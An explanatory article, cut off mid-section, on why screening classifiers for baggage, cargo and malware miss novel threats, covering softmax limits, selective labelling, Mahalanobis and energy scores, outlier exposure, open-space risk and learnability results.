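# Detecting new kinds of threat in security screening of baggage, cargo and software

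## What can a screening classifier not see?

Security screening means checking a large number of items, such as suitcases, parcels, shipping containers and computer files, for the few that hide a weapon, contraband or malicious code. Airports, customs agencies and antivirus companies don't have time to examine everything closely, so they run a quick check first and save the slow examination for items that look suspicious. Many of the quick checks use a classifier, a program trained on past examples labelled "knife", "ransomware" or "harmless", for instance.

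Nobody can label a threat until someone has found it, so a concealer (anyone who hides a threat from screening, such as a smuggler, an attacker or a malware author) can try something that no label describes. Sabatino (2026), a senior official at U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), told Congress that smuggling organisations can adjust their concealment tactics to evade detection. Novelty detection covers methods that flag items unlike the training data. An ordinary classifier does not flag such items by itself, for mostly arithmetic reasons.

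### From scan to alarm

An X-ray scanner sends a beam through a bag and measures what comes out on the other side. *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* (Akcay and Breckon, 2020) gives the beam's remaining intensity as I = I₀e^(−μx), where I₀ is the starting intensity, x the thickness of the material and μ a number that depends on the material. Dense things let little through. Modern machines repeat the measurement at several energies to estimate atomic number as well, which software shows as false colours. Most scanners in service produce a flat image from a single direction, and human operators still do most of the inspecting, according to *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025).

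Screening of checked luggage at US airports relies more on automation. A computed tomography (CT) scanner builds a three-dimensional image, and software estimates the material properties of each object and compares them with criteria from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). A National Academies committee that studied these machines in 2008 and 2009 pointed out that CT finds objects whose estimated properties fall within a set range, which is not, strictly speaking, the same as detecting explosives. At that time, the range covered only certain explosives. According to TSA's *“Stand-Alone” Baggage Screening System Schematic*, when a bag triggers an alarm, an officer in a resolution room views its image and decides whether someone should open the bag. Carry-on bags go through a similar process. TSA (2020) expected that with checkpoint CT, only items that trigger an alarm would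 need further inspection, and GAO, the US government's audit office, lists explosive trace detection among the secondary checks.

The National Academies committee also described bags that leave the machine without a decision because X-rays could not penetrate a solid object or the bag was poorly positioned on the belt. Those bags go straight to the inspection room. So a baggage line has a category for images that the software can't process, but none for an object that shows up clearly and matches nothing on the list.

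At a land border, officers check the scan of a truck or car for anomalies. If they find one, they inspect the vehicle with dogs or small cameras for hard-to-reach spaces, or search it by hand. Benedict (2026), in *Border Security*, reports that 8 percent of passenger vehicles and 27 percent of commercial ones passed through a large scanner in fiscal year 2024. Targeting software and intelligence help US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) choose which shipments to examine. The threshold is often an officer's judgement rather than a number, though that may change. CDO Magazine's *US Customs and Border Protection Seeks AI Tools* (2026) reported that CBP asked industry in April 2026 for AI tools to help analyse the images.

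Software screening is the most automated of these settings. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026) describe a typical sequence in *FDM*. A scanner on the user's computer first compares a file with signatures, which are patterns from known malware, and quarantines any match. If nothing matches, a local model scores the file, and the scanner sends it to the vendor's cloud for deeper analysis only if the score is above a threshold. Analysts and automated tools there confirm new threats, and the vendor sends new signatures and an updated model to every computer.

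Microsoft (2017) describes a case in which the threshold for blocking files let new ransomware through. On 24 October 2017 a user in St. Petersburg downloaded the ransomware, later known as Bad Rabbit. A cloud classifier gave it an 81.6 percent probability of being malware. The default setting blocked files only at 90 percent or above, so the ransomware ran. Meanwhile the service ran its own copy in a sandbox, an isolated machine for watching what a program does, and the added evidence raised the score to 90.7 percent. Fourteen minutes after the first download, the service blocked the file for the tenth customer to encounter it, after nine others had already run it.

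A threat that raises no alarm is a miss. The detection rate is the share of threats that raise an alarm, TP/(TP + FN), where TP is the number of detected threats and FN the number of misses. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that raise an alarm, FP/(FP + TN), where FP is the number of false alarms and TN the number of harmless items that raise no alarm. A threshold of 80 percent would have stopped Bad Rabbit at the first computer, but it would also have blocked more legitimate programs, because lowering a threshold either raises each rate or leaves it unchanged.

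### Why the classifier always has an answer

Bad Rabbit got a middling score, which is what the second check was for. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) describes an explicit version of this with two cut-offs. Low scores count as harmless, high scores count as malicious, and scores in between go to the next, slower level. This works if unfamiliar threats score in the middle, but often they don't.

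A closed-set classifier assigns every item to one of the classes in its training data. Developers fix a list of labels and collect examples of each. For every example, a neural network computes one raw score per label, and a formula called softmax turns the raw scores into probabilities:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

where z_k is the raw score for label k and K is the number of labels. Training adjusts the network, over many passes through the examples, so that the correct label's probability goes up. In use, the label with the highest probability wins. The probabilities always sum to one over the known labels, so an image of something else still goes to whichever known class scores highest, as Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, pointed out. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) likewise traces the closed-set character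 of these networks to this normalisation.

Suppose a baggage classifier has three labels, two of them for threats, and raises an alarm when the combined probability of the threat labels reaches 10 percent. It processes an ordinary jacket, then a dangerous device of a kind absent from its training data.

| Label | Raw score, jacket | Raw score, unfamiliar device | Probability, both items |
|---|---|---|---|
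| Handgun | 1 | −5 | 0.7% |
| Knife | 2 | −4 | 1.8% |
| Harmless | 6 | 0 | 97.6% |

For the device, the exponentials are 0.0067, 0.0183 and 1, which sum to 1.025, so the harmless label gets 1/1.025, or 97.6 percent. The threat labels together get about 2.4 percent, so there is no alarm. The jacket gets the same percentages, even though its raw scores are all six points higher, because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. This discards the six-point difference, which might indicate that the jacket resembles the training data and the device doesn't. The "97.6 percent harmless" only compares the three labels and doesn't estimate the chance that the device is safe.

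A classifier can give unfamiliar items high raw scores. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks, a very common type, almost always give high-confidence predictions for inputs far from their training data. These networks are piecewise linear, so the gaps between raw scores keep growing as an input moves far enough in one direction, and softmax turns wide gaps into near-certainty. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also describes unjustifiably high confidence for unknown items that resemble a known class.

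Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give what is probably the most basic explanation. Training rewards a network only for features that separate the known classes from each other, so a network that separates cats from dogs need not represent whatever makes an airplane different from both. They trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which never required it to tell cats from dogs. They then tried to pick out dogs by how far the network's internal features for them lay from those of the training images. The result was 0.537, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

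Bendale and Boult argue that adding an "other" label and training it on miscellaneous objects handles only the objects that developers thought of, because nobody can collect examples of everything else. In their experiments, rejecting inputs whose highest class probability is low helps somewhat, but only a small fraction of unknown inputs get low probabilities.

### Four kinds of novelty

"New" covers several situations in screening, and a method that deals with one may be useless for another.

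A new threat class is a kind of object or program that no training label covers, so a classifier limited to those labels cannot identify it correctly. Machine learning researchers call the arrival of unseen classes semantic shift. For malware, it usually means a new family, a group of programs with common code or origin.

A new variant belongs to a known class but looks different. Velayudhan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) warn in *STING-BEE* that a model trained on handguns may fail on rifles because of their shape, or overlook 3D-printed guns because their material shows up in different colours. Malware authors likewise revise existing families. Whether an item is a new variant or a new class depends on how the classes are labelled. A rifle is a new variant if the known class is labelled "firearm", but a new class if it is labelled "handgun".

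A known threat can also arrive under new concealment, which changes its surroundings and therefore its image, but not the object itself. Velayudhan and colleagues treated concealment as a separate factor in their dataset of 46,642 baggage scans, systematically varying each threat's position, angle and degree of covering. For files, the rough equivalent is packing or encryption, which changes the stored bytes but not what the program does. Good concealment is a particular problem for novelty detection because it makes an item look more ordinary, so a system that flags strange items may miss it.

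The remaining kind is a new harmless product that only looks strange. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested this on a network that reads the raw bytes of a file. Canale removed from training all the harmless programs built with one set of software tools, then had the network score them. The classifier would send 0.09 percent of harmless files from familiar tools to a sandbox, compared with 29.9 percent of those from the unfamiliar tools, and 18 percent of the unfamiliar group got a malware score above 0.999. The network had apparently learned which tools tend to go with malware, so it confidently mistook these harmless files for malware, the opposite of the error made on the device in the table.

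Software that measures only how unusual an item is can give a new kind of threat and a new harmless product the same score. Telling them apart requires further evidence about harm, from an officer, a sandbox or a search.

### The labelling loop

Vendors and agencies retrain classifiers on recent cases, but the labels omit missed threats when they come only from parcels the classifier flagged. Suppose 20 of 10,000 parcels contain a threat. The classifier flags 212 parcels, and inspectors, who we assume make no mistakes, find that 12 contain threats and 200 are harmless. The true detection rate is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent, and the false alarm rate is 200 out of 9,980, or about 2 percent. But the agency's records include only the 12 threats that were flagged, so the detection rate calculated from those records is 100 percent.

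*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes this kind of record as Y = Z × Y\*. Y\* is 1 if the item is a threat and 0 if it is harmless, Z is 1 if somebody inspected it and 0 otherwise, and Y is the value in the database. The eight missed parcels have Y\* = 1 and Z = 0, so the database records them as 0, the same as a harmless parcel. If the agency trains its next classifier on these records, it will be using those eight parcels as examples of harmless ones. If it leaves out uninspected parcels, the training data will omit the eight and give the next classifier more examples of what the old one already caught.

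*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) uses "selective labels" to mean data in which past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases, and explains that the standard statistical corrections for biased samples often can't fix the problem. Human selection makes the bias harder to model, because an officer may pull over a truck for something about the driver that never enters the database. Customs agencies face the problem on a large scale, since they normally start with the most suspicious declaration and work down the list until they run out of staff. *GraphFC* (2023), which ranks declarations by predicted fraud, reports that inspection rates above 90 percent are rare. Inspecting some items at random is one way to avoid learning only from the items that past decisions selected.

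Seizure totals have the same gap. Sabatino reported that large scanners examined over 17 million sea containers, rail cars and vehicles in fiscal year 2025 and led to the seizure of 110,000 pounds of narcotics. Calculating a detection rate would also require knowing how much got through, including narcotics in vehicles that no one scanned, for which there is no image to review.

Malware researchers are somewhat better off because they can check a file again later. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 3.2 million files from VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on each upload. The researchers called a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it, and benign if none did on a rescan at least 30 days after the first upload. The delay matters because 6,315 of the malicious files had escaped every product at first.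 But a file that every product continues to miss is still labelled benign, and the researchers discarded files that met neither rule, which are presumably among the harder ones. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) notes that true labels usually arrive after a significant delay, so anyone running a live detector can make only limited use of alarms for falling accuracy that depend on them.

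### Three kinds of test

A conventional test can't reveal any of this because it is closed-set, which *SmoothOperator* (2026) defines as every test item belonging to a training class. A classifier can therefore score 99 percent and still have no useful response to anything else. Researchers have three main ways to do better, each addressing a harder question than the last.

A held-out-class test removes a threat class from the training data, then measures whether the detector flags it. Among the X-ray datasets that Cani and colleagues list, FSOD comes close, with 15 classes for training and 5 new ones for evaluation. But it is designed for few-shot detection, where the model gets a handful of labelled examples of each new class, and a strict held-out-class test would supply none. The larger limitation is that the "new" threat is an object the researchers already had, and nobody chose or altered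 it to get past a scanner.

A time-split test trains a classifier on older data and tests it on newer data, so anything new in the test is whatever appeared in the meantime. It measures the effect of concept drift, which is change over time in the data, or in how features relate to labels, that makes a trained model less accurate. Joyce and colleagues put the first 52 weeks of their files into the training set and the last 12 weeks into the test set. The average score can overstate how well a detector handles new threats, because most files resemble those from the month before. The test set contains 75 malware families with ten or more files there and none in training, but they total only 2,709 files, under 1 percent of the malicious files in the test. A detector could miss all of them and its detection rate would fall by less than one percentage point. Malware authors were also adapting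 during those weeks, but presumably to the antivirus products on the market rather than to the classifier in the experiment.

In an adaptive test, someone changes the threat to evade the detector being tested. This is the closest of the three to what a concealer does, and the hardest to standardise. X-Adv, another dataset on Cani and colleagues' list, contains deliberately misleading images of concealed objects that take the scanner's characteristics into account. But the images are fixed, so they test a newer detector only against attacks made before it existed. Bendale and Boult left adversarial images out of their experiments because the result would have depended mostly on which images they chose to generate. A detection rate from an adaptive test therefore means little unless it is reported with who adapted the threat, what they knew about the detector and how many attempts they had.

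## How can a system flag something it has never been shown?

A novelty detector gives each item a novelty score and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Developers can build the score and set the threshold using only items they already have, so they don't need an example of the new threat. However, they must assume something about how new threats will differ from familiar items, and that assumption can be wrong.

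Two kinds of system use such scores. Anomaly detectors build a model of ordinary items and flag those that deviate from it. Open-set recognition systems sort items into known classes and reject any that belong to none of them. Much of the research goes under the name "out-of-distribution detection", which covers both.

### Distance from ordinary parcels

The simplest anomaly detector describes ordinary items with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Suppose a customs agency takes two measurements of every parcel and shifts them so that the average harmless parcel sits at (0, 0). The measurements are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1, so harmless parcels spread twice as far in the first direction as in the second. The squared Mahalanobis distance allows for this by dividing each squared deviation by its variance:

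d² = x₁²/4 + x₂²/1

The general formula, which also handles correlated measurements, is d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. The Gaussian density is proportional to exp(−d²/2), so flagging parcels with a large d is the same as flagging parcels in regions of low density. With two measurements, 95 percent of harmless parcels have a d² below 5.99.

| Parcel | d² | Harmless parcels at least this unusual | Alarm |
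|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, at (4, 0) | 4 | 13.5% | No |
| Harmless, at (0, 4) | 16 | 0.03% | Yes |
| Threat, at (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 78% | No |

Both harmless parcels are four units from the average, but only one lies in a direction where parcels rarely vary that much. The threat passes easily because about 78 percent of harmless parcels are more unusual than it is, and a threshold low enough to catch it would stop all of those too. A better model of harmless parcels wouldn't help, because the model in this example is exactly right. The mistake is assuming that threats lie far from ordinary parcels.

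### Setting the threshold

Real measurements rarely follow a Gaussian, so developers usually set the threshold from data. They run the detector on harmless items that they did not use to build it, sort the scores, and choose a threshold that 95 percent of the scores fall below. With 1,000 harmless parcels, the threshold is just above the 950th-lowest score, and the remaining 50 parcels cause false alarms.

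This fixes the false alarm rate at about 5 percent for as long as the traffic stays similar, whatever the score measures, even if it is a random number. It doesn't fix the detection rate, because no threats went into the calculation. A random score would catch only 5 percent of threats.

Research papers often report FPR95, which can confuse people who work in screening. These papers treat familiar items as the "positives", so a false positive is an unfamiliar item that passes as familiar. FPR95 is therefore the miss rate when the false alarm rate is 5 percent. The other common figure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar item gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. The cat, truck and airplane network's score of 0.537 for dogs is an AUROC.

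Setting a threshold for a very low false alarm rate takes a lot of harmless items. If the agency wants a rate of 0.1 percent, only one of its 1,000 parcels will be above the threshold, which is too few to set it reliably. The parcels also have to be free of threats, and if the agency uses uninspected ones, they will include some threats that it missed.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes an extreme version of that mistake. A detector for scanned documents had to flag memos as a new class, but the documents that defined "ordinary" included memos. Its AUROC was 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. When Balachandran deleted the memos from those documents and retrained the models, the AUROC rose to 0.911. A few missed threats among thousands of parcels should do far less damage than a whole class of documents, but they also make similar threats look more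 ordinary.

### Distance in learned features

An X-ray image has far too many pixels to treat like two measurements on a parcel, and a single pixel reveals little about whether an object is strange. Developers therefore tend to work with features, the list of numbers that a neural network computes just before its final class scores. A common method fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class and measures the distance to the nearest one:

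score(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the item's feature list, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. Another option is to drop the Gaussians, store the features of every normal image in a "memory bank", and look up a new item's closest matches. *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues, 2024) points out that this needs a vast collection of normal images to work well, and that the memory often grows with the collection. An ordinary object that is missing from the bank will look new.

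Both versions assume that unfamiliar items have unfamiliar features, but the dogs did not. To estimate the best that any feature-based method could do, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a simple linear classifier with access to the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A working detector never has access to the unfamiliar ones. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on a difficult set of new classes. Changing the distance formula is unlikely to recover that loss.

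The other part of the failure occurs because many irrelevant features obscure the ones that carry the information. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated one set of unfamiliar images raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in one of the networks tested, the directions that helped with one set of images made detection worse on others. A screening agency that tunes its detector on one held-out weapon could likewise make it worse at detecting other weapons.

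### Rebuilding the image

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from that list. Developers train it on ordinary images only. The novelty score is the difference between the original image and the rebuilt one, for example the sum of the absolute differences between their pixels. The network should rebuild images unlike its training images less accurately, which gives them higher scores.

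Akcay, Atapour-Abarghouei and Breckon (2018), in *GANomaly*, developed this approach with X-ray screening as one of their applications. Their system compresses the image to a list z, rebuilds the image from z, and then uses another encoder to compress the rebuilt image to a list ẑ. The score compares the two lists rather than the two images:

A(x) = ‖z − ẑ‖₁

Training reduces a weighted sum of three losses, which measure the differences between the pixels of the original and rebuilt images, between z and ẑ, and between the internal features that a separate network, the discriminator, computes for real and rebuilt images. Akcay and colleagues hypothesise that when a bag contains something abnormal, the decoder leaves it out of the rebuilt image, so ẑ lacks it too and differs from z.

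This fails if the network has become good at copying shapes in general, because it can then rebuild the weapon too, and the score stays low. Reconstruction methods also struggle with complex textures and structures, according to Isaac-Medina and colleagues, and a packed suitcase has plenty of both. Ordinary clutter can therefore raise the score even when the bag contains no threat.

### Using the classifier's own scores

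An agency that already has a classifier can use it to detect novelty with little extra work, by flagging items whose highest class probability is low. But in the earlier baggage example, the classifier gave both the jacket and the unfamiliar device a 97.6 percent probability of being harmless, so no threshold on that probability could separate them.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the raw scores before softmax discards their overall level. Their energy score is

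E(x) = −T log [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(z_K/T)]

where the z's are the raw scores and T is a constant, usually 1. Higher energy means more novel. The jacket gets an energy of −6.02 and the device −0.02, so the full six-point gap survives. The researchers show a pair of real images with the same pattern. The top probabilities were 1.0 for the familiar image and 0.99 for the unfamiliar one, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

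They also explain that this should work because training a classifier tends to lower the energy of its training items. But ordinary training doesn't guarantee that energy is high everywhere else. Hein and colleagues' result about confidence far from the training data matters here too, because if the largest raw score keeps growing as an item gets stranger, its energy keeps falling, and a very strange item can look more familiar than the training data.

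Liu and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on six collections of unfamiliar images. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the average miss rate was 51 percent using the highest probability and 33 percent using energy. The average AUROC improved much less, from 90.9 to 91.9 percent, and it fell on two of the six collections, so the benefit depends a good deal on the threshold. On a harder benchmark with 1,000 known classes, Li and colleagues tested 14 networks and found an average miss rate above 60 percent for scores of this type, including energy.

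They argue that these scores measure doubt about which known label fits, but detecting something new requires knowing whether any of them fits. In their tests, ordinary photographs containing several known objects got uncertain predictions, while pictures of striped textures, which belonged to no known class, got predictions about as confident as those for familiar images. In baggage screening, the equivalent would be an alarm for an odd pair of scissors that the classifier cannot clearly distinguish from a knife, and no alarm for an unfamiliar device.

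Buying a more accurate classifier doesn't reliably improve detection of new threats. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) used 21 scoring methods to compare 56 networks with the same architecture but different training, and found that accuracy on known classes didn't reliably predict how well a network detected unfamiliar ones.

### Training on stand-ins for the unknown

If ordinary training doesn't prepare a network for strange items, developers can add some. Outlier exposure takes a collection of unrelated images and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all the labels when it processes them:

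loss = (average error on known items) + α × (average error on outliers)

The "correct" answer for an outlier is a probability of 1/K for each of the K labels, and α sets how much the outliers count. Liu and colleagues used a variant that pushes the outliers' energy above a set level. Their average miss rate on the six collections fell from 33 percent to 3.3 percent.

That is a huge improvement, but the outliers came from a very broad collection of web images, which probably included many that resembled the test images. Li and colleagues used a narrower set, training a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of an extra "unseen" class. The network then classified bottles and cans as unseen, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. An agency that trains on stand-ins for unknown threats assumes that the next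 threat will look more like the stand-ins than like its ordinary traffic.

Outlier exposure can also reduce accuracy on altered images of known classes, by more than 10 percent in another experiment by the same researchers. A known weapon seen through a new model of scanner is one such altered image, so a baggage program that uses outlier exposure might miss some known threats it would otherwise have caught, even as it detects some new ones.

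Where no suitable outliers exist, developers can make them up. Isaac-Medina and colleagues start with a network that draws boxes around every object in an image without naming them. Software sorts the objects' features into clusters and fits a Gaussian to each. It then samples a batch of points from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely as a fake outlier. A small network learns to tell real objects from the fakes by their energy. The fakes are lists of feature values rather than pictures, so developers don't have to imagine what an unknown weapon looks like.

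Because the fakes sit at the edges of the clusters, this training tightens the boundary around ordinary objects, but it doesn't help detect a threat deep inside a cluster, like the parcel at (1, 0.5). Other researchers have objected that a point at the edge of one cluster may fall in the middle of another, so the network would learn to treat ordinary objects as strange.

### Searching by name

An open-vocabulary detector looks for any object a user names, including objects without labelled training images. It picks out regions of the image that might contain an object and computes a list of numerical features, z, for each. A text encoder turns each name the user supplies, such as "power bank", into a list w of the same length. The detector compares z with each w by cosine similarity, (w · z)/(‖w‖‖z‖), and gives each region the name with the highest similarity.

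These detectors learn to connect words with pictures from huge numbers of colour photographs, and the connection fails on X-rays, where the same object looks quite different. *Superpowering Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors for X-ray Vision* (Garcia-Fernandez, Vaquero and colleagues, 2025) replaces the text with a description built from images. If the agency has X-rays of the named object, the system uses those. Otherwise it finds photographs on the web, cuts out the object and recolours it to match how its material looks in an X-ray. A language model identifies the material, such as wood for a violin. The detector then compares images with images and needs no retraining.

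Open-vocabulary detection, which looks for objects that match a written description, could be very useful when intelligence officers hear about a new kind of object before anyone has seized one. But somebody still has to think of the object and describe it, so the method extends the list of known threats without replacing a detector for unlisted ones.

### How much empty space gets a label

*Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) formally explains why ordinary classifiers do badly on unfamiliar items. A linear classifier divides all possible items with a flat boundary and gives everything on one side the same label, however far it is from any training example.

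Return to the parcels, and suppose the known threats cluster around (10, 0). A linear classifier might put its boundary at x₁ = 5 and call everything to the left harmless. That includes a parcel at (−80, 30), where no one has ever seen a parcel of any kind. Scheirer and colleagues measure this with open-space risk:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

The function f(x) is 1 where the classifier assigns the label in question and 0 elsewhere. O is the open space, far from known examples, and S is a large ball that contains both the open space and the examples. For the parcels, S has a radius of 100, and O is everything in S outside the ellipse that holds 95 percent of harmless parcels. The ellipse has an area of about 38, but the classifier labels an area of about 16,700 as harmless, so 99.8 percent of that area is open space.

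Scheirer and colleagues define open-set recognition as minimising R_O + λR_E, where R_O is the open-space risk, R_E is the error on the training data, and λ sets the balance between them. Their method adds a second boundary on the far side of the known examples, so that the label covers a slice of space rather than half of it. The Gaussian detector accepts only points inside the ellipse, which reduces the open-space risk in this example to zero.

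A screening system needs a tight boundary around "harmless". If it instead draws tight boundaries around "handgun" and "knife" and treats everything else as harmless, it will pass an unfamiliar device. Even with a boundary around "harmless", a detector with no open-space risk still misses the threat at (1, 0.5), because open-space risk measures volume and that threat is inside the ellipse.

### Why a perfect density model isn't enough

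It is tempting to think that the remaining errors come from crude models, and that with enough data the low-density items would turn out to be the anomalies. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this is wrong even for a model with no error, because density depends on how one chooses to express a measurement. If f is a reversible change of units or coordinates, then

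p(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

The denominator is the factor by which f stretches the space around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it, even though the items themselves do not change.

In X-ray scanning, the scale used to record a measurement can determine which objects count as anomalies, even when the false alarm rate is fixed. Suppose that the fraction of the beam that gets through harmless objects is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The probability density is then 1 everywhere, and no object stands out. Now suppose the same measurement is recorded as absorption, the negative logarithm of that fraction, which is the μx in the X-ray formula. An object that lets through 90 percent of the beam now has a density of 0.9, and one that lets through 1 percent has a density of 0.01. A 95 percent threshold on absorption flags every object that lets through less than 5 percent of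 the beam, so it raises false alarms on 5 percent of harmless objects.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can produce nearly any ranking of items by density. Even if the overall distribution is fixed in advance, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of an ordinary item and an outlier, as long as there are two or more measurements. To prove this, they spread the data evenly over a cube, rotate a small region so that the two items trade places, and then reverse the spreading.

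Engineers choose a scanner's colour scale, compression and image size for reasons unrelated to density models, but Le Lan and Dinh argue that these choices still affect the model's results. They accept that deliberate tampering is rare in practice. Their result also weakens one argument for the energy score. Liu and colleagues recommend the score partly because it is aligned with the density of the inputs, but even perfect alignment would not guarantee that it detects anomalies.

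Scoring items by the ratio of two densities, one for ordinary items and one for some broader background, avoids the problem because the stretching factor appears in both and cancels. In a comparison in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), such a ratio separates familiar from unfamiliar data better than density alone. But someone has to specify the background, which amounts to guessing how anomalies are distributed.

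### When can a detector learn to spot the unknown?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a conference paper from 2022, looked for conditions under which any algorithm could succeed. They call the problem learnable if some algorithm A, trained on n familiar items S, satisfies

E[R(A(S)) − min R(h)] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows

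R is the expected error on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar items, and min R(h) is the lowest error that any rule in the chosen family can reach. A single algorithm must meet this condition for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar items under consideration, because nobody knows in advance which combination will occur.

If the set of combinations is unrestricted, the problem is not learnable, because harmless parcels and threats can overlap. When both can appear at (1, 0.5), the best decision there depends on how common threats are at that point, and a training set of harmless parcels contains no information about that.

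Ruling out overlap isn't enough, because any finite set of harmless parcels leaves gaps, and a gap might contain harmless parcels that haven't arrived yet or a new threat. Fang and colleagues prove that for standard neural networks the problem remains unlearnable even without overlap, unless the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital scans is finite, but it is so large that this exception is of little help. They also find conditions under which the problem is learnable. One is that a single rule comes close to the best possible result on the familiar items and on every kind of unfamiliar item that might accompany them. They conclude that people should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

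Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, thought these results were too pessimistic, given that detectors often do reasonably well in experiments. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the amount of training data needed can vary from case to case, with no limit fixed in advance. A lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar items is still not enough to make detection learnable, but a guaranteed minimum distance τ between them is. Applied to parcels, their algorithm accepts anything within τ of a harmless parcel already on record and flags everything else. It never misses a threat, because no threat can be that close to a harmless parcel. It raises many false alarms at first, but these become rarer as more harmless parcels are recorded. If there is also a limit on how widely harmless parcels can vary, the agency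 can work out beforehand how many records it needs.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in experiments because the test data happen to have helpful properties of this kind. That is plausible for photographs of cats and trucks, which nobody has altered to look alike. It is a much less safe assumption for smuggling, because smugglers try to remove the gap between contraband and ordinary goods. But the gap depends on what the agency measures. Two parcels with the same size and weight may look very different in a CT scan, so a better sensor can restore a gap that the smuggler had closed.

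### Are the methods measuring the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues argue that the whole approach of using a classifier trained on known classes is misconceived, because having unusual features or an uncertain prediction is not the same as coming from a different source. They also reject several popular fixes, including running many versions of a network and treating disagreement between them as a sign of novelty. The versions disagree less as familiar training data accumulate, even though unfamiliar items are as common as before. Detection improves with larger networks, but only slowly.

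They also don't think that modelling the ordinary items directly solves the problem. In their example, familiar items follow a Gaussian centred on 0 and unfamiliar items a Gaussian centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar items, which scores novelty by distance from 0, has an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model that puts the centre far to the left gets about 0.92, because it treats only large values as strange and the unfamiliar items happen to have large values. But nobody could choose this model without knowing where the unfamiliar items were.

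Across 19 settings without the memo mistake, Balachandran found that a simple classifier given labelled examples of the new class could detect it from the network's responses with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. Detectors without those examples did worse. So the responses usually contained the necessary information, but these detectors couldn't identify which part of it mattered. This suggests that once a screening agency has seized one example of a new threat, it could find others much more easily without rebuilding the whole system, but it doesn't help the agency find the first. Balachandran also found that an elaborate detector, which measured how the network responded when parts of it were switched off, did not meaningfully improve on plain Mahalanobis distance.

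Li and colleagues seem right that these methods come with no guarantee, and the learnability results support this. But an agency might still reasonably want a detector that catches two thirds of unfamiliar items, if the false alarms are manageable. The errors that Li and colleagues call irreducible are irreducible only for a given set of features, and their paper agrees that pre-training on many classes generally helps. A network trained to distinguish thousands of ordinary objects is more likely to represent whatever is odd about a new one.

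### Unusual and dangerous

What an officer wants to know is the probability that a parcel is a threat. Bayes' rule gives it as

P(threat | x) = π p(x | threat) / [π p(x | threat) + (1 − π) p(x | harmless)]

where π is the share of parcels that are threats. An anomaly detector estimates p(x | harmless) and has nothing to say about p(x | threat).

Suppose one parcel in 1,000 is a threat, and smugglers have learned to pack theirs so that the measurements cluster around (1, 0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.4 in each direction. A parcel at (1, 0.5) has about a 1.6 percent chance of being a threat, 16 times the average, but the detector passes it. The parcel at (0, 4), which the detector flags, has practically no chance of being one. Opening the unusual parcels would be a poor use of the officers' time here, but the agency couldn't tell without knowing how smugglers pack, and it doesn't know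 that when the method of concealment is new.

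## How well does this work on X-rays of bags, parcels and cargo?

X-ray studies of novelty detection mostly use held-out-class tests, usually with firearms as the held-out class. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count. In one experiment below, the detection rate for the same guns is either 36 or 92 percent, and a false alarm rate of 2 percent could mean 2 percent of parcels or 2 percent of the objects inside them.

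### Judging a whole parcel at once

In an early study of parcel screening, *Unexpected Item in the Bagging Area*, Griffin modelled ordinary parcels using X-rays from the UK Home Office. The model contained no firearms, yet it flagged 90 percent of the firearms in the test, with false alarms on 18 percent of ordinary parcels.

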